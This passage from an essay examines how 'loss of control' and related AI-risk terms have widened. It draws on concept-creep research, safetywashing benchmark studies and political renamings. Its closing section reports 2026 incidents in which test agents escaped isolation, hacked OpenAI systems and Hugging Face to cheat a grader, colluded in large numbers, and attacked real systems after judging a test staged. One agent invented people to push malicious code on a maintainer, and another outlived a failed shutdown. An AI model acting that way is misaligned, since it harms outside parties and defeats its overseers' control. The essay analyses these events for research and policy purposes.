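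She may also decide that the service is exaggerating on purpose. It would then seem more like the boy in the fable, who lied, than an honest forecaster does, and could lose more trust than it would by being wrong. An inflated name also doesn't bring the relief of a near miss. A family that comes up from the basement is relieved to find its house standing, but a reader who clicks on a "loss of control incident" and finds a deleted folder has only lost a few minutes.

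The evidence on false alarms therefore does little to settle whether label inflation is harmless, as Lim and colleagues' surveys might suggest, or dangerous, as Simmons and Sutter's casualty figures might. The two problems also have different remedies. A forecaster who issues too many false alarms can raise the threshold, add a probability or explain what went wrong. If an incident tracker's reports are accurate, its maintainers have no forecast to improve and would have to change the label.

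Warnings that AI systems may one day escape everyone's control are forecasts, so the research applies more directly to them. But a tornado warning expires within hours at most, and everybody then knows whether it was false, while a warning of eventual loss of control usually has no end date. After a year, a critic can call it a false alarm, the person who gave it can say the danger is still coming, and neither can prove the other wrong. Without an agreed count of false alarms, nobody can calculate a false-alarm ratio or measure how people respond to it. Researchers who want a fair record would have to attach a date and a probability to each warning, as weather forecasters do.

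## Concept creep: how words for harm widened in psychology

Concept creep is the spread of a harm-related concept to milder cases or new kinds of cases. The looser use of "loss of control" resembles concept creep more closely than it resembles false alarms. In *Concept Creep* (2016), the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had greatly widened six concepts: abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice.

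Haslam called a concept's spread to milder cases vertical creep and its spread to new kinds of case horizontal creep. Applying "loss of control" to an agent that ignores "stop" for four minutes is vertical creep, while applying it to a chatbot that refuses to write a false accusation is horizontal creep.

### How "trauma" and "bullying" spread

"Trauma" comes from the Greek for "wound", and doctors long used it only for bodily injuries. In the late 19th century, Sigmund Freud and Pierre Janet helped extend it to injuries of the mind. Haslam and McGrath (2020), in *The Creeping Concept of Trauma*, class this as horizontal creep, since a psychological injury is a different kind of harm but not necessarily a milder one. The older meaning still dominated the first edition of the DSM, the diagnostic manual of American psychiatry, which in 1952 used "trauma" and related words 76 times, almost always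 about head injuries.

Vertical creep came with later editions of the DSM. The 1980 edition introduced post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), which psychiatrists could diagnose only after an event "outside the range of usual human experience", such as combat, rape or a natural disaster. Bereavement and marital conflict did not count. The 1987 and 1994 editions put more weight on how distressed the person was and also included some events that had happened to other people. By 2001, one study found that 89.6% of Americans had been through a qualifying event.

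The DSM revisions reflected evidence about which events typically led to post-traumatic symptoms, and Haslam and McGrath don't accuse the psychiatrists of carelessness. Defenders of a broad definition of "loss of control" reason similarly when they say minor incidents and catastrophes could come from the same mechanism. But everyday speakers went much further than the DSM and applied "trauma" to minor upsets. Some clinicians now distinguish "small-t trauma" from "big-T Trauma".

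The meaning of "bullying" also widened both vertically and horizontally. In the 1970s, researchers used the word for aggression among children that was repeated, intentional and aimed at somebody weaker. They later relaxed all three conditions, so a single unintended act against an equal or a superior can now count. Dropping the repetition requirement was vertical creep, and extending the word from playgrounds to offices was horizontal creep.

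Researchers also came to accept the recipient's view of whether there was intent, harm or an imbalance of power, according to an article in The Conversation. If "loss of control" changed in a similar way, an incident could be classed as a loss of control just because it annoyed the operator. The Observatory's scoring rules are meant to prevent this.

### Proposed causes

Haslam's main explanation is that people in Western societies have become more sensitive to harm and therefore treat lesser harms as problems. In support, Haslam and McGrath describe evidence that people who apply one of these concepts broadly tend to apply the others broadly too, and tend to hold a morality based on harm. They also describe how, from about 1980, words about harm and care became much more common in a huge collection of digitised books, around when the concepts were widening fastest. This timing is consistent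 with Haslam's explanation, but many other things also changed after 1980.

Some people may widen a word on purpose. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls them "opprobrium entrepreneurs", because they extend a term of condemnation to behaviour that others still tolerate.

Frequent use may widen a word's meaning. In psychology abstracts, "trauma" was almost 25 times as common in 2018 as in the 1970s, relative to other words. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of 'anxiety' and 'depression' been normalized or pathologized?*, cite statistical analyses suggesting that this growth in use helped to broaden its meaning. They also list a decline in serious harm as a possible cause.

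### What people do when bad cases become rare

*Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) tested that idea in seven experiments. In one, 48 Harvard students looked at 800 computer-generated faces, each for half a second, and said whether the person was a threat. The faces came from a series of 60, ranging from not very threatening to very threatening. For the first 200 trials, half the faces came from the threatening end of the series. That share then fell in steps to 6% for one group and stayed at 50% for the other.

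As threatening faces became rare, students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier judged harmless. Students who were still shown as many threatening faces as before did not change their standard.

The same thing happened with written material. Another 84 students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. For some of them, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. These students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give volunteers an itch-causing plant as a remedy for itching.

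The other five experiments used dots that ranged from purple to blue. Students widened their definition of blue even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer, told them to stay consistent, and offered $10 to the five most consistent people. When blue dots became more common instead, students rejected dots they had previously called blue.

Levari and colleagues conclude that people who work on a social problem may not notice their own success. But widening a category is sometimes reasonable. Daniel Gilbert, one of the researchers, gave Big Think the example of an emergency room doctor who makes a patient with a broken arm wait when the room is full of gunshot victims. On a quiet night, the doctor could reasonably treat the same arm as an emergency.

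*Exposure to descriptions of traumatic events narrows one's concept of trauma* (Jones, Levari and colleagues, 2022) reports two similar experiments with the word "trauma". American adults read short descriptions, such as "broke a leg in a bicycle accident", and decided whether each was a trauma. In one experiment, severe events gradually became rarer. In the other, each participant saw only severe events or only milder ones. The results suggest that people judge an event partly by how bad it is compared with others they have seen.

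The effect can also reverse. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, repeated the dot experiment with 51 people and cut the share of blue dots from 50% to 10%. Without feedback on their answers, participants widened their definition of "blue", as before. But when they learned after every answer whether they were right, the same people narrowed it and missed some dots that were plainly blue.

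Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and compensate. People who get feedback see that more and more of their mistakes are false alarms, so they become more cautious about saying "blue". That caution can be dangerous when the rare thing matters. In an earlier simulation of airport baggage screening, people missed considerably more guns and knives when the share of bags containing one fell from 50% to 2%.

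### Measuring breadth and severity in old texts

These experiments last about an hour, but the meanings of words change over decades, so researchers use software to compare how people used a word in different years.

Breadth measures horizontal creep. Software turns the words around each use of a term into a list of numbers, so that similar contexts get similar lists. If the lists vary more in one decade than in an earlier one, people are using the term in a wider range of contexts. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (2024) reports that "addiction", "bullying" and "trauma" have broadened in academic psychology. "Addiction", for example, became linked to gaming and smartphones. But a word can become more common without broadening. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* describes a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts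 in which five harm-related words all became more frequent but only some became broader.

To measure vertical creep, researchers use an index of emotional severity. They take the five words on either side of a term and look them up in a survey in which Americans rated nearly 14,000 words on two scales from 1 to 9:

severity = unpleasantness + emotional arousal

The result can range from 2 to 18. "Depression" scores 11.8, "disorder" 10.1 and "symptom" 9.8, while the average word near "anxiety" scores 7.9. The researchers then average the scores for each year. If people have begun to use a term for milder things, the average should fall.

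Baes and colleagues found in *The semantic inflation of 'trauma' in psychology* (2023) that "trauma" had moved into less severe contexts in psychology abstracts. Xiao and colleagues expected the same of "anxiety" and "depression", since critics say people now use both words for ordinary worry and sadness. They analysed 133 million words of psychology abstracts and more than 500 million words of general American text from 1970 to 2018. Both words had moved into more severe contexts in both collections.

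Pisl, Bucur and Podina (2025), in *Revisiting the Semantic Severity of Anxiety and Depression*, then tried to replicate these results using the opening paragraphs of 4.7 million *New York Times* articles from 1970 to 2023.

| Word | Psychology abstracts | General American text | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trauma | Milder contexts | Not tested in these studies | No clear change |
| Anxiety | More severe | More severe | No clear change |
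| Depression | More severe | More severe | More severe |

The rise seems to be due to a change in subject matter. In the 1970s, the words that appeared most often near "anxiety" in psychology abstracts were "test", "state" and "measure". By the 2010s they were "depression", "disorder" and "symptom". Pisl and colleagues found that the rise for "depression" was no longer significant once they accounted for how much each article focused on mental health.

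These results count against the idea that every widened word gets weaker, but they don't rule out vertical creep. Xiao and colleagues point out that people may be using clinical language for milder distress than before. A student who is nervous about an exam and says she has "symptoms of an anxiety disorder" raises the index, even though her case is mild. The index measures the language around a word, which may not match how bad the described events were.

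Pisl and colleagues also compared the names of specific disorders, such as "anorexia", with umbrella terms such as "mental illness". Over the whole period, the specific names as a group moved into slightly milder contexts, by about 0.2 points on the 16-point range, but the umbrella terms did not. Individual disorders did not consistently move into milder contexts, so the most likely reason for the group's shift is that newspapers wrote more about milder or newly recognised conditions.

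Their explanation is that people think of a category in terms of a typical member. Somebody who meets a three-legged dog calls it a dog but still pictures dogs with four legs. Similarly, people may accept a mild condition as a mental disorder while still thinking of mental disorders as severe. The label then makes the mild condition seem worse.

The evidence for that hypothesis is thin. A clear decline in one set of terms and no clear change in another doesn't show that their trends differ. The results also depend on the choice of texts. "Worry" became more severe in the *New York Times* but less severe in an earlier study of general American writing, and Pisl and colleagues acknowledge that differences between collections may be larger than the trends they were looking for.

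### Does widening do harm?

*Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious* (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct test of whether mild examples weaken a word. In five studies, the researchers gave 1,819 Americans mild examples, severe examples or a mixture of both, and asked about workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment. Xiao and colleagues summarise the "trauma" results as showing that a broader meaning can lead people to judge trauma less severe and less important to society. Because the researchers chose which examples each person saw, the studies are much better evidence of cause and effect than a trend in old newspapers. However, they measured what people think of a harm, and someone who rates bullying as less serious might still help a colleague who is badly bullied.

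A broad concept may also make people feel worse. In *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?* (2020), Payton Jones and Richard McNally randomly assigned participants to tasks that encouraged either a narrow or a broad idea of trauma, then showed them a film clip with a mutilated corpse. People with broader beliefs about trauma had more intense negative emotions and were more likely to call watching the clip a personal trauma.

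That result compares people by their beliefs, not by the group the researchers assigned them to, so it doesn't clearly show that a broad concept caused the distress. People with broad concepts of harm also tend to feel somewhat more vulnerable in general, according to Haslam and McGrath, and that could explain both their beliefs and their reaction to the film.

Widening a concept can also do good. A broader definition of "bullying" lets employees challenge a tyrannical manager, and a broader definition of "mental disorder" lets people who previously fitted no diagnosis get treatment. *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale* describes two popular accounts of the growing attention to harm. One, often associated with the political left, is that people are finally noticing suffering they used to ignore, and the other, often associated with the right, is that people are becoming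 fragile. Haslam thinks there is some truth in both.

These benefits are greatest when something practical depends on the word. A patient could not receive a diagnosis of PTSD without a qualifying event, however bad the symptoms. Very little depends on whether a deleted folder counts as a loss of control, because someone whose photographs an agent erased has a real grievance but can complain, sue or ask for a refund without using the term. The case for a wider definition is stronger in a reporting law such as California's SB 53.

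### Predictions for "loss of control"

The studies above examined words such as "trauma" and "anxiety" and judgements of faces and dots. None examined terms for AI risk, so their implications for "loss of control" are predictions.

If frequent use widens a word's meaning, we would expect the meaning of "loss of control" to keep widening as more journalists and officials use it, whatever AI systems do. If opprobrium entrepreneurs are responsible for the widening, we would expect campaigners to use the term more broadly than AI companies, which have reason to prefer a narrow sense.

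Levari and colleagues' results predict that people will widen "loss of control" when serious cases become rare and narrow it when they become common. But there are no confirmed cases in the strict sense, so these can't become rarer. Someone who reviews AI incidents all day is more like the participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment who saw only the milder events, and would probably be inclined to apply the term to the worst incidents they see, such as a wiped inbox. If AI models began breaking out of their test environments every week, the same reviewer would probably stop applying it to wiped inboxes.

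A run of serious incidents could therefore help researchers test two of these explanations against each other. The term should narrow after such a run if people judge each case against the others they have seen, and widen if its meaning depends on how often people use it. Researchers could compare the events that newspapers called a "loss of control" before and after the Hugging Face hack of July 2026. The Observatory's count would be poorly suited to this test, because its language model scores each post separately against a written rubric and doesn't compare it with earlier posts.

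Lyu and colleagues' findings suggest that feedback also affects how broadly people apply a term. Newspaper readers seldom learn how an incident turned out, so little stops them from widening the term. An incident-response team that investigates every case will probably become stricter, and might then miss a serious one. Lyu and colleagues propose mixing a few cases with known answers into the work of people such as radiologists, to keep their standards steady. An AI company could do the same with old incidents it has already classified, though nobody yet knows how well such occasional feedback works.

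It is harder to predict whether "loss of control" will lose its force or make minor events sound grave. Dakin and colleagues' experiments suggest that people who read about deleted folders described as "loss of control" will come to take loss of control less seriously. Pisl and colleagues' idea of a typical member suggests instead that people will keep picturing a runaway system and so think a deleted folder is worse than it is. Haslam and McGrath make a related point that "trauma" suggests lasting damage even when applied to a passing upset. "Loss of control" may likewise suggest that nobody has regained control, even when the engineer killed the process after four minutes.

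Both could happen, to different people. Readers who see the details of many minor incidents are in much the same position as Dakin and colleagues' participants and may start to take the term less seriously, so the critics' worry about weaker warnings applies to them. Readers who see only a headline count of "loss of control incidents" have no mild examples to correct their impression, so they may imagine hundreds of near-catastrophes. The danger then is an excessive response, such as a law written for catastrophes that also covers edited configuration files.

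Anyone testing these predictions on old texts will have to avoid the problem Xiao and colleagues ran into. Articles about AI incidents often mention catastrophe or extinction, so the severity index for "loss of control" could rise even while journalists apply the term to smaller and smaller events. A better method would be to randomly sample articles from each year, remove the label and commentary, and have people rate only how much damage the AI system did and how hard it was to stop.

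## How the meanings of "alignment" and "AI safety" widened

"Alignment" and "AI safety" both widened before "loss of control" did. They make a closer comparison than "trauma" or "bullying", because many of the same researchers, companies and governments use all three AI terms.

### From powerful agents to polite chatbots

Early writers on alignment mostly had in mind future AI systems capable enough to pursue a badly chosen goal in ways that people could not stop. In April 2018 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave the word one of its best-known definitions. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) called an AI system A aligned with its operator H if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". An aligned system can still make mistakes, like a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The definition does not cover what people ought to want.

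Christiano's alignment *problem* was how to build powerful systems with this property. His undated funding note, *AI alignment topics*, is narrower still. It offers money for work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general, and that concerns irreversible effects on society rather than short-term problems.

Researchers then applied the idea to language models. Christiano went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to an interview by Filan (2021). In January 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained on people's ratings of its answers, as a way of aligning language models with their users. People preferred answers from a small InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. "Aligned" here meant that the model did what the user asked instead of rambling.

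That use fits Christiano's definition, except that the system isn't powerful. Politeness is harder to fit. When a chatbot refuses to write the tenant's false accusation against her landlord, it isn't trying to do what she wants. It is aligned only if the H in Christiano's definition is the company that made it, or if "alignment" means good behaviour in general. In 2021 researchers at Anthropic had already proposed "helpful, honest and harmless" as a description of an aligned assistant, so the word could cover both doing what a user asks and refusing to do it.

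In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, Christiano wrote that if companies used alignment to train "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems", people frustrated with those systems might turn against alignment itself. The researcher Stephen Casper quoted the passage and agreed with it, but rejected the idea that work on existential risk is separate from work on present systems.

By July 2023 people often used "alignment" and "AI safety" interchangeably. In *AI alignment*, Matuschak calls this misleading because an aligned AI "still poses terrible risk". A system that does what its operator wants is dangerous if the operator wants to build a weapon.

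### "AI safety" was never as strict

"AI safety" covered minor mishaps almost from the start. One of the field's most cited early papers, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), dealt with accidents in general, and its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase.

Some researchers avoided the term "AI safety" because it was so broad. In 2020 Andrew Critch and David Krueger published a research agenda with "human existential safety" in its title. In *All of Andrew Critch's Comments + Replies*, Critch explains that they avoided "AI safety" and other noncommittal labels because they did not want readers to treat existential risk as a far-off concern that could wait.

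Governments took a broader view of "AI safety." When Britain launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the stated goal was to explore all the risks, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. The government's examples ranged from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

There were good reasons to use the terms this broadly. Rewarding a model for answers that people prefer can make a chatbot less rude, and a later version of the same technique might help keep a far more capable system obedient. Researchers who work on today's products learn which methods fail in practice. A biased model that rejects someone's job application also does real harm, and it is hard to argue that this harm isn't a safety problem just because it isn't fatal.

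A broad term also helps to build coalitions. In the same month, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It mentions bias and privacy as well as catastrophic harm and problems of control. A declaration about human extinction alone would probably have attracted fewer signatures.

### Safetywashing

Safetywashing means presenting capability work or ordinary product work as progress on safety. Scholl (2022) proposed the word in *Safetywashing* to make the practice easier to notice. One of his examples was a company that wanted to train models to operate every piece of software with a programming interface and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

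In reply, the researcher Dan Hendrycks recommended a questionnaire for authors who claim that their paper reduces existential risk. Sceptics pointed out that authors can think of a story in which almost any AI paper reduces that risk. Investigators can check a power company's green claims by measuring its emissions, but they had no such measure for AI safety claims.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether a model's score on a safety benchmark, or standard test, measures anything beyond the model's general capability. Hendrycks contributed the idea for the study.

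They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. They rescaled every test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that no test would dominate just because its scores were more spread out. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from model to model:

capability score = w₁ × score on test 1 + w₂ × score on test 2 + … + w₁₂ × score on test 12

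This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, because models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others. Llama-3 70B, for example, scored 4.58, while a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

Next, Ren and colleagues gave the same models a range of safety benchmarks, reversing the scale where necessary so that higher scores always meant safer models. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by capability. The correlation is 100% if the two rankings are identical, 0% if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. Two capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety benchmark with a correlation that high is hard to distinguish from a capability test. The researchers treated correlations below 40% as low.

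| What the benchmark is supposed to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision of systems that outperform people | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
| Absence of social bias | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
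| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
| Resistance to prompts designed to defeat safeguards | Three kinds of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Ethical conduct in text adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's preferred answer | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lack of knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −81.1% to −87.5% |

Scores on around half the benchmarks, including both alignment ones, correlated closely with capability. In Chatbot Arena, one of the alignment benchmarks, members of the public see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. People like clever answers, so a company can improve its "alignment" score by training a larger model.

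The weapons result is nearly true by definition, since a model that is better at chemistry is also better at dangerous chemistry. The sycophancy result is more worrying, because the more capable models were more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear.

Even the choice of formula can turn a safety measure into a capability measure. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, on which lower is better, and which combines two things:

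Brier score = calibration error + a term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate

Suppose one model assigns 60% confidence to every answer and gets 60% right, while another assigns 95% and gets 95% right. Both are perfectly calibrated, with zero calibration error. But the first has a Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. The second model looks about five times better on a supposed test of calibration only because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, performance on the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

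These results date from July 2024, before coding agents were widely used, and describe chat models that mostly answered questions. Some later events fit them. AI companies now routinely report GPQA as a test of scientific reasoning, although its creators meant it for research on supervising superhuman systems. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and said it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. Evaluators have since paid more attention to scheming, which the study did not test. The same check would be useful for scheming tests, because a model too weak to scheme will pass any of them.

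### Did the loose terms misdirect research?

Ren and colleagues showed that a score labelled "alignment" or "truthfulness" can rise without any work aimed specifically at safety. They say this ambiguity is "potentially misdirecting research efforts", but they did not show how many researchers or how much money it sent to the wrong problem. Their closest example of such misdirection is "scalable oversight", which began as research on supervising systems whose work people can't fully judge. They report that researchers increasingly use the term for methods that improve models' mathematics.

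A high correlation also doesn't make a safety property unimportant. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users, whatever caused the improvement. The correlation suggests the problem will probably shrink as models improve, so safety specialists might do more good elsewhere.

Vague language is only one cause. Ren and colleagues also blame three habits: people assume that whatever a safety team publishes is safety research, companies want to look responsible, and researchers describe their work in terms that funders like. Stricter definitions would not remove any of these. ETHICS has a fairly clear purpose, to test whether a model recognises everyday moral considerations, yet its scores correlated more strongly with capability than those of either alignment benchmark. The researchers therefore recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation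 with capability.

The study describes some safety research as a case of the jangle fallacy, the mistaken belief that two things differ because they have different names. The wide use of "loss of control" can lead to the opposite error, which psychologists call the jingle fallacy. People may think that a deleted folder and a runaway system are the same kind of thing because both are called "loss of control". The study is therefore good evidence that labels can hide what researchers are measuring, but only indirect evidence about the label "loss of control".

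### From "Safety" to "Security"

A field that uses its terms loosely might also lose political support. On 14 February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect a focus on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later the technology secretary, Kyle (2025), told the chair of a parliamentary committee in a letter that the change matched "public expectations" and that other programmes in the department would deal with bias.

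This could be a result of the term covering too much. The wide sense of "AI safety" had brought bias into the institute's remit, and the government dropped both the word "safety" and that part of the remit. It remained worried about control. Kyle mentions in his letter risks that come "from the models themselves", and the institute later funded the Loss of Control Observatory.

But ministers didn't complain that "safety" was vague. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics who disagreed, including Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of technology. "Security" isn't a very precise replacement either, if it includes both biological weapons and fraud.

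Politics better explains the timing. Three days before the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Fortune (2025) observed that Kyle "struck a very similar note" when he spoke of unleashing AI and growing the economy. In June 2025, the US government also removed "safety" from the name of its own institute.

In the United States, some safety policies later returned as security measures. President Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. In June 2026 he signed an order on AI and cybersecurity in which he asked for a month's access to advanced models before their release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The Democratic senator Mark Warner called parts of it a "rehash" of proposals in the 2023 order,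 Eastern Mirror reports. AI had become much better at hacking by then, which gave Trump a new reason to act. But if Warner is right, the objection to the 2023 order was at least partly about who proposed the measures and what they called them.

### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The official reason was that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology (quoted in Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Politico called the change an effort to rebrand AI "amid calls to rein in its development" (quoted in Political Wire, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'*). The same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference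 for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*).

"Superintelligence" normally means a hypothetical intellect that surpasses people in virtually every field. Trump's order gives "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of AI, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people, including spam filters. This is an extreme case of label inflation, and it happened through a single order rather than gradually over decades.

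So far the renaming has mostly caused confusion. Existing laws, regulations and contracts still refer to artificial intelligence, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but Giella found that half of the 12 projects listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor told state agencies to keep using the old term. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

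The confusion could still affect policy. Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to ban superintelligence, and anyone who learned the word from a federal website could think the ban would cover spam filters.

Officials seem to have cared more about what terms suggested than about how exact they were, so vagueness is probably not the main reason that terms lose political support. Britain replaced "safety" with "security", which is about as vague. "Superintelligence" had a much clearer meaning than either, and the White House took it over for its promotional value.

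Two governments are too few to support a firm conclusion, and vagueness may have made the British change easier. The institute's remit was so broad that Kyle could cut part of it and still say its work would not change.

### What carries over to "loss of control"

Christiano's prediction about alignment is the closest precedent for the fear that minor incidents will discredit "loss of control". Some of the anger Christiano expected did appear. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) cites an earlier order against ideological bias in AI. But that complaint was about bias, and "alignment" largely escaped blame. One possible reason is that people who are angry with a product may never learn the term researchers use for what annoyed them.

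Widening the meaning of "loss of control" is riskier than widening that of "alignment", because "alignment" is jargon, whereas anyone who reads a headline about a "loss of control incident" will think they understand it. If the incident turns out to be a deleted folder, they will know which phrase misled them.

The British case suggests that a serious concern can survive the loss of a broad label, since work on control continued after Britain dropped the word "safety". Separating the serious part from the rest would be harder if both were called "loss of control". A minister could stop counting deleted folders and keep a programme on runaway systems, but would have to explain why only the second kind of "loss of control" mattered.

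Researchers who preferred the older, stricter meanings of "alignment" and "AI safety" rarely persuaded the public to give up the wider ones. Instead, they added qualifiers, such as "intent alignment" for Christiano's definition and "existential safety" for Critch and Krueger's subject. Specialists could do the same for the strict sense of "loss of control", with a phrase such as "irrecoverable loss of control".

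Ren and colleagues' method could also help show how far the Observatory's count reflects how much people use AI agents. If AI companies released usage figures, a researcher could rank products by recorded incidents and by tasks attempted, then calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

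## The agent incidents of 2026 and the dispute over "rogue AI"

In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies and testers disclosed that agents had left their test environments and acted against real companies, websites and people. Researchers had predicted such incidents for years, but according to Fortune (2026), people often dismissed the predictions as "hypothetical or alarmist". By then, trackers were also applying the term "loss of control" to deleted folders. The response to the incidents is therefore the closest thing so far to a test of whether overuse of the term has made people stop listening to warnings.

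### What the developers and testers reported

The largest incident began with an internal OpenAI test of how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 exercises, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents stuck on these exercises bypassed the controls meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. They then broke into parts of OpenAI's own research systems and into Hugging Face, mainly to cheat. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the grader would require more, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

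METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the behaviour. Ajeya Cotra, one of its investigators, had expected to find a few escaped agents. According to her account, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), METR instead discovered that 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate and that 700 of them worked together against Hugging Face. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week on the main message board METR studied.

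The attack on Hugging Face did limited immediate damage. The company reported it to the police before learning whose models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Its chief executive called the incident "possibly the first of its kind" in a statement quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. IST reports that Claude reached the open internet in six of them, the earliest in April, and gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a real connection open. In one case, code from the exercise ran on 15 systems belonging to people unconnected with the test. Claude had reasoned that such an action would be a real attack, and "not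 okay", if the internet were real, but it then concluded that the environment was staged and went ahead.

On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published an *Incident Report* describing "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations during a routine hacking test. Such action occurred in 10 of 122 runs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, and AISI recorded 19 actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent invented several people and used them to press the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

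In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents at once under its new reporting framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Its agents had also reached websites run by Australia's government and attempted to hack one belonging to the US Department of Education. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that more disclosures were coming, though he knew of none as severe, and called the incidents "a sign of things to come" (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*).

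### How close the incidents came to loss of control

Observers told Booth that the Hugging Face attack was the first real case of loss of control. It doesn't meet the strict definition, because people regained control without great difficulty. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, and OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, the day its own security alert led it to investigate.

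The worst failure was in people's ability to see what the agents were doing. OpenAI dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May. One of its teams noticed some of this activity within days, but the managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. For almost eight weeks, the company could probably have stopped the agents at any time but didn't know it needed to. That is a much more serious reduction in oversight than the one the engineer experienced during her four minutes with the log files.

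In *Did OpenAI lose control?*, Ruiz describes an incident on 20 September in which an agent found a gap in its network filter and reached an outside chatbot. An automatic shutdown should have ended the run but failed, and the agent continued for another two and a half hours. The agent did far less than the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but a failed shutdown is closer to the strict sense of "loss of control" than an unread log is, because someone who reads the log can then shut the agent down.

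IST rated the summer's incidents Level 2 on its own scale of loss-of-control risk, which runs to Level 5, because the agents had moved from test environments to real systems and several warning signs had appeared together. It was most concerned by the AISI case, in which an agent deceived people. IST also judged that the agents were fixed on finishing their immediate task and had no broader goal, and it criticized commentators for either being very alarmist or playing the events down too much.

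The same assessment contains some of the best evidence for the precursor argument. The weakness through which OpenAI's agents escaped already existed when earlier models ran into the same obstacle and gave up. Those earlier attempts would have looked trivial to anyone reviewing them, but a more persistent model later got through. OpenAI would have benefited from recording the failed attempts and asking what a more capable model would do, and it could have done this without calling them a loss of control.

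### Had anyone restricted the agents?

Journalists mostly called the agents "rogue". A typical headline was ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026). Critics soon raised two objections to the word, which are less alike than they first seem.

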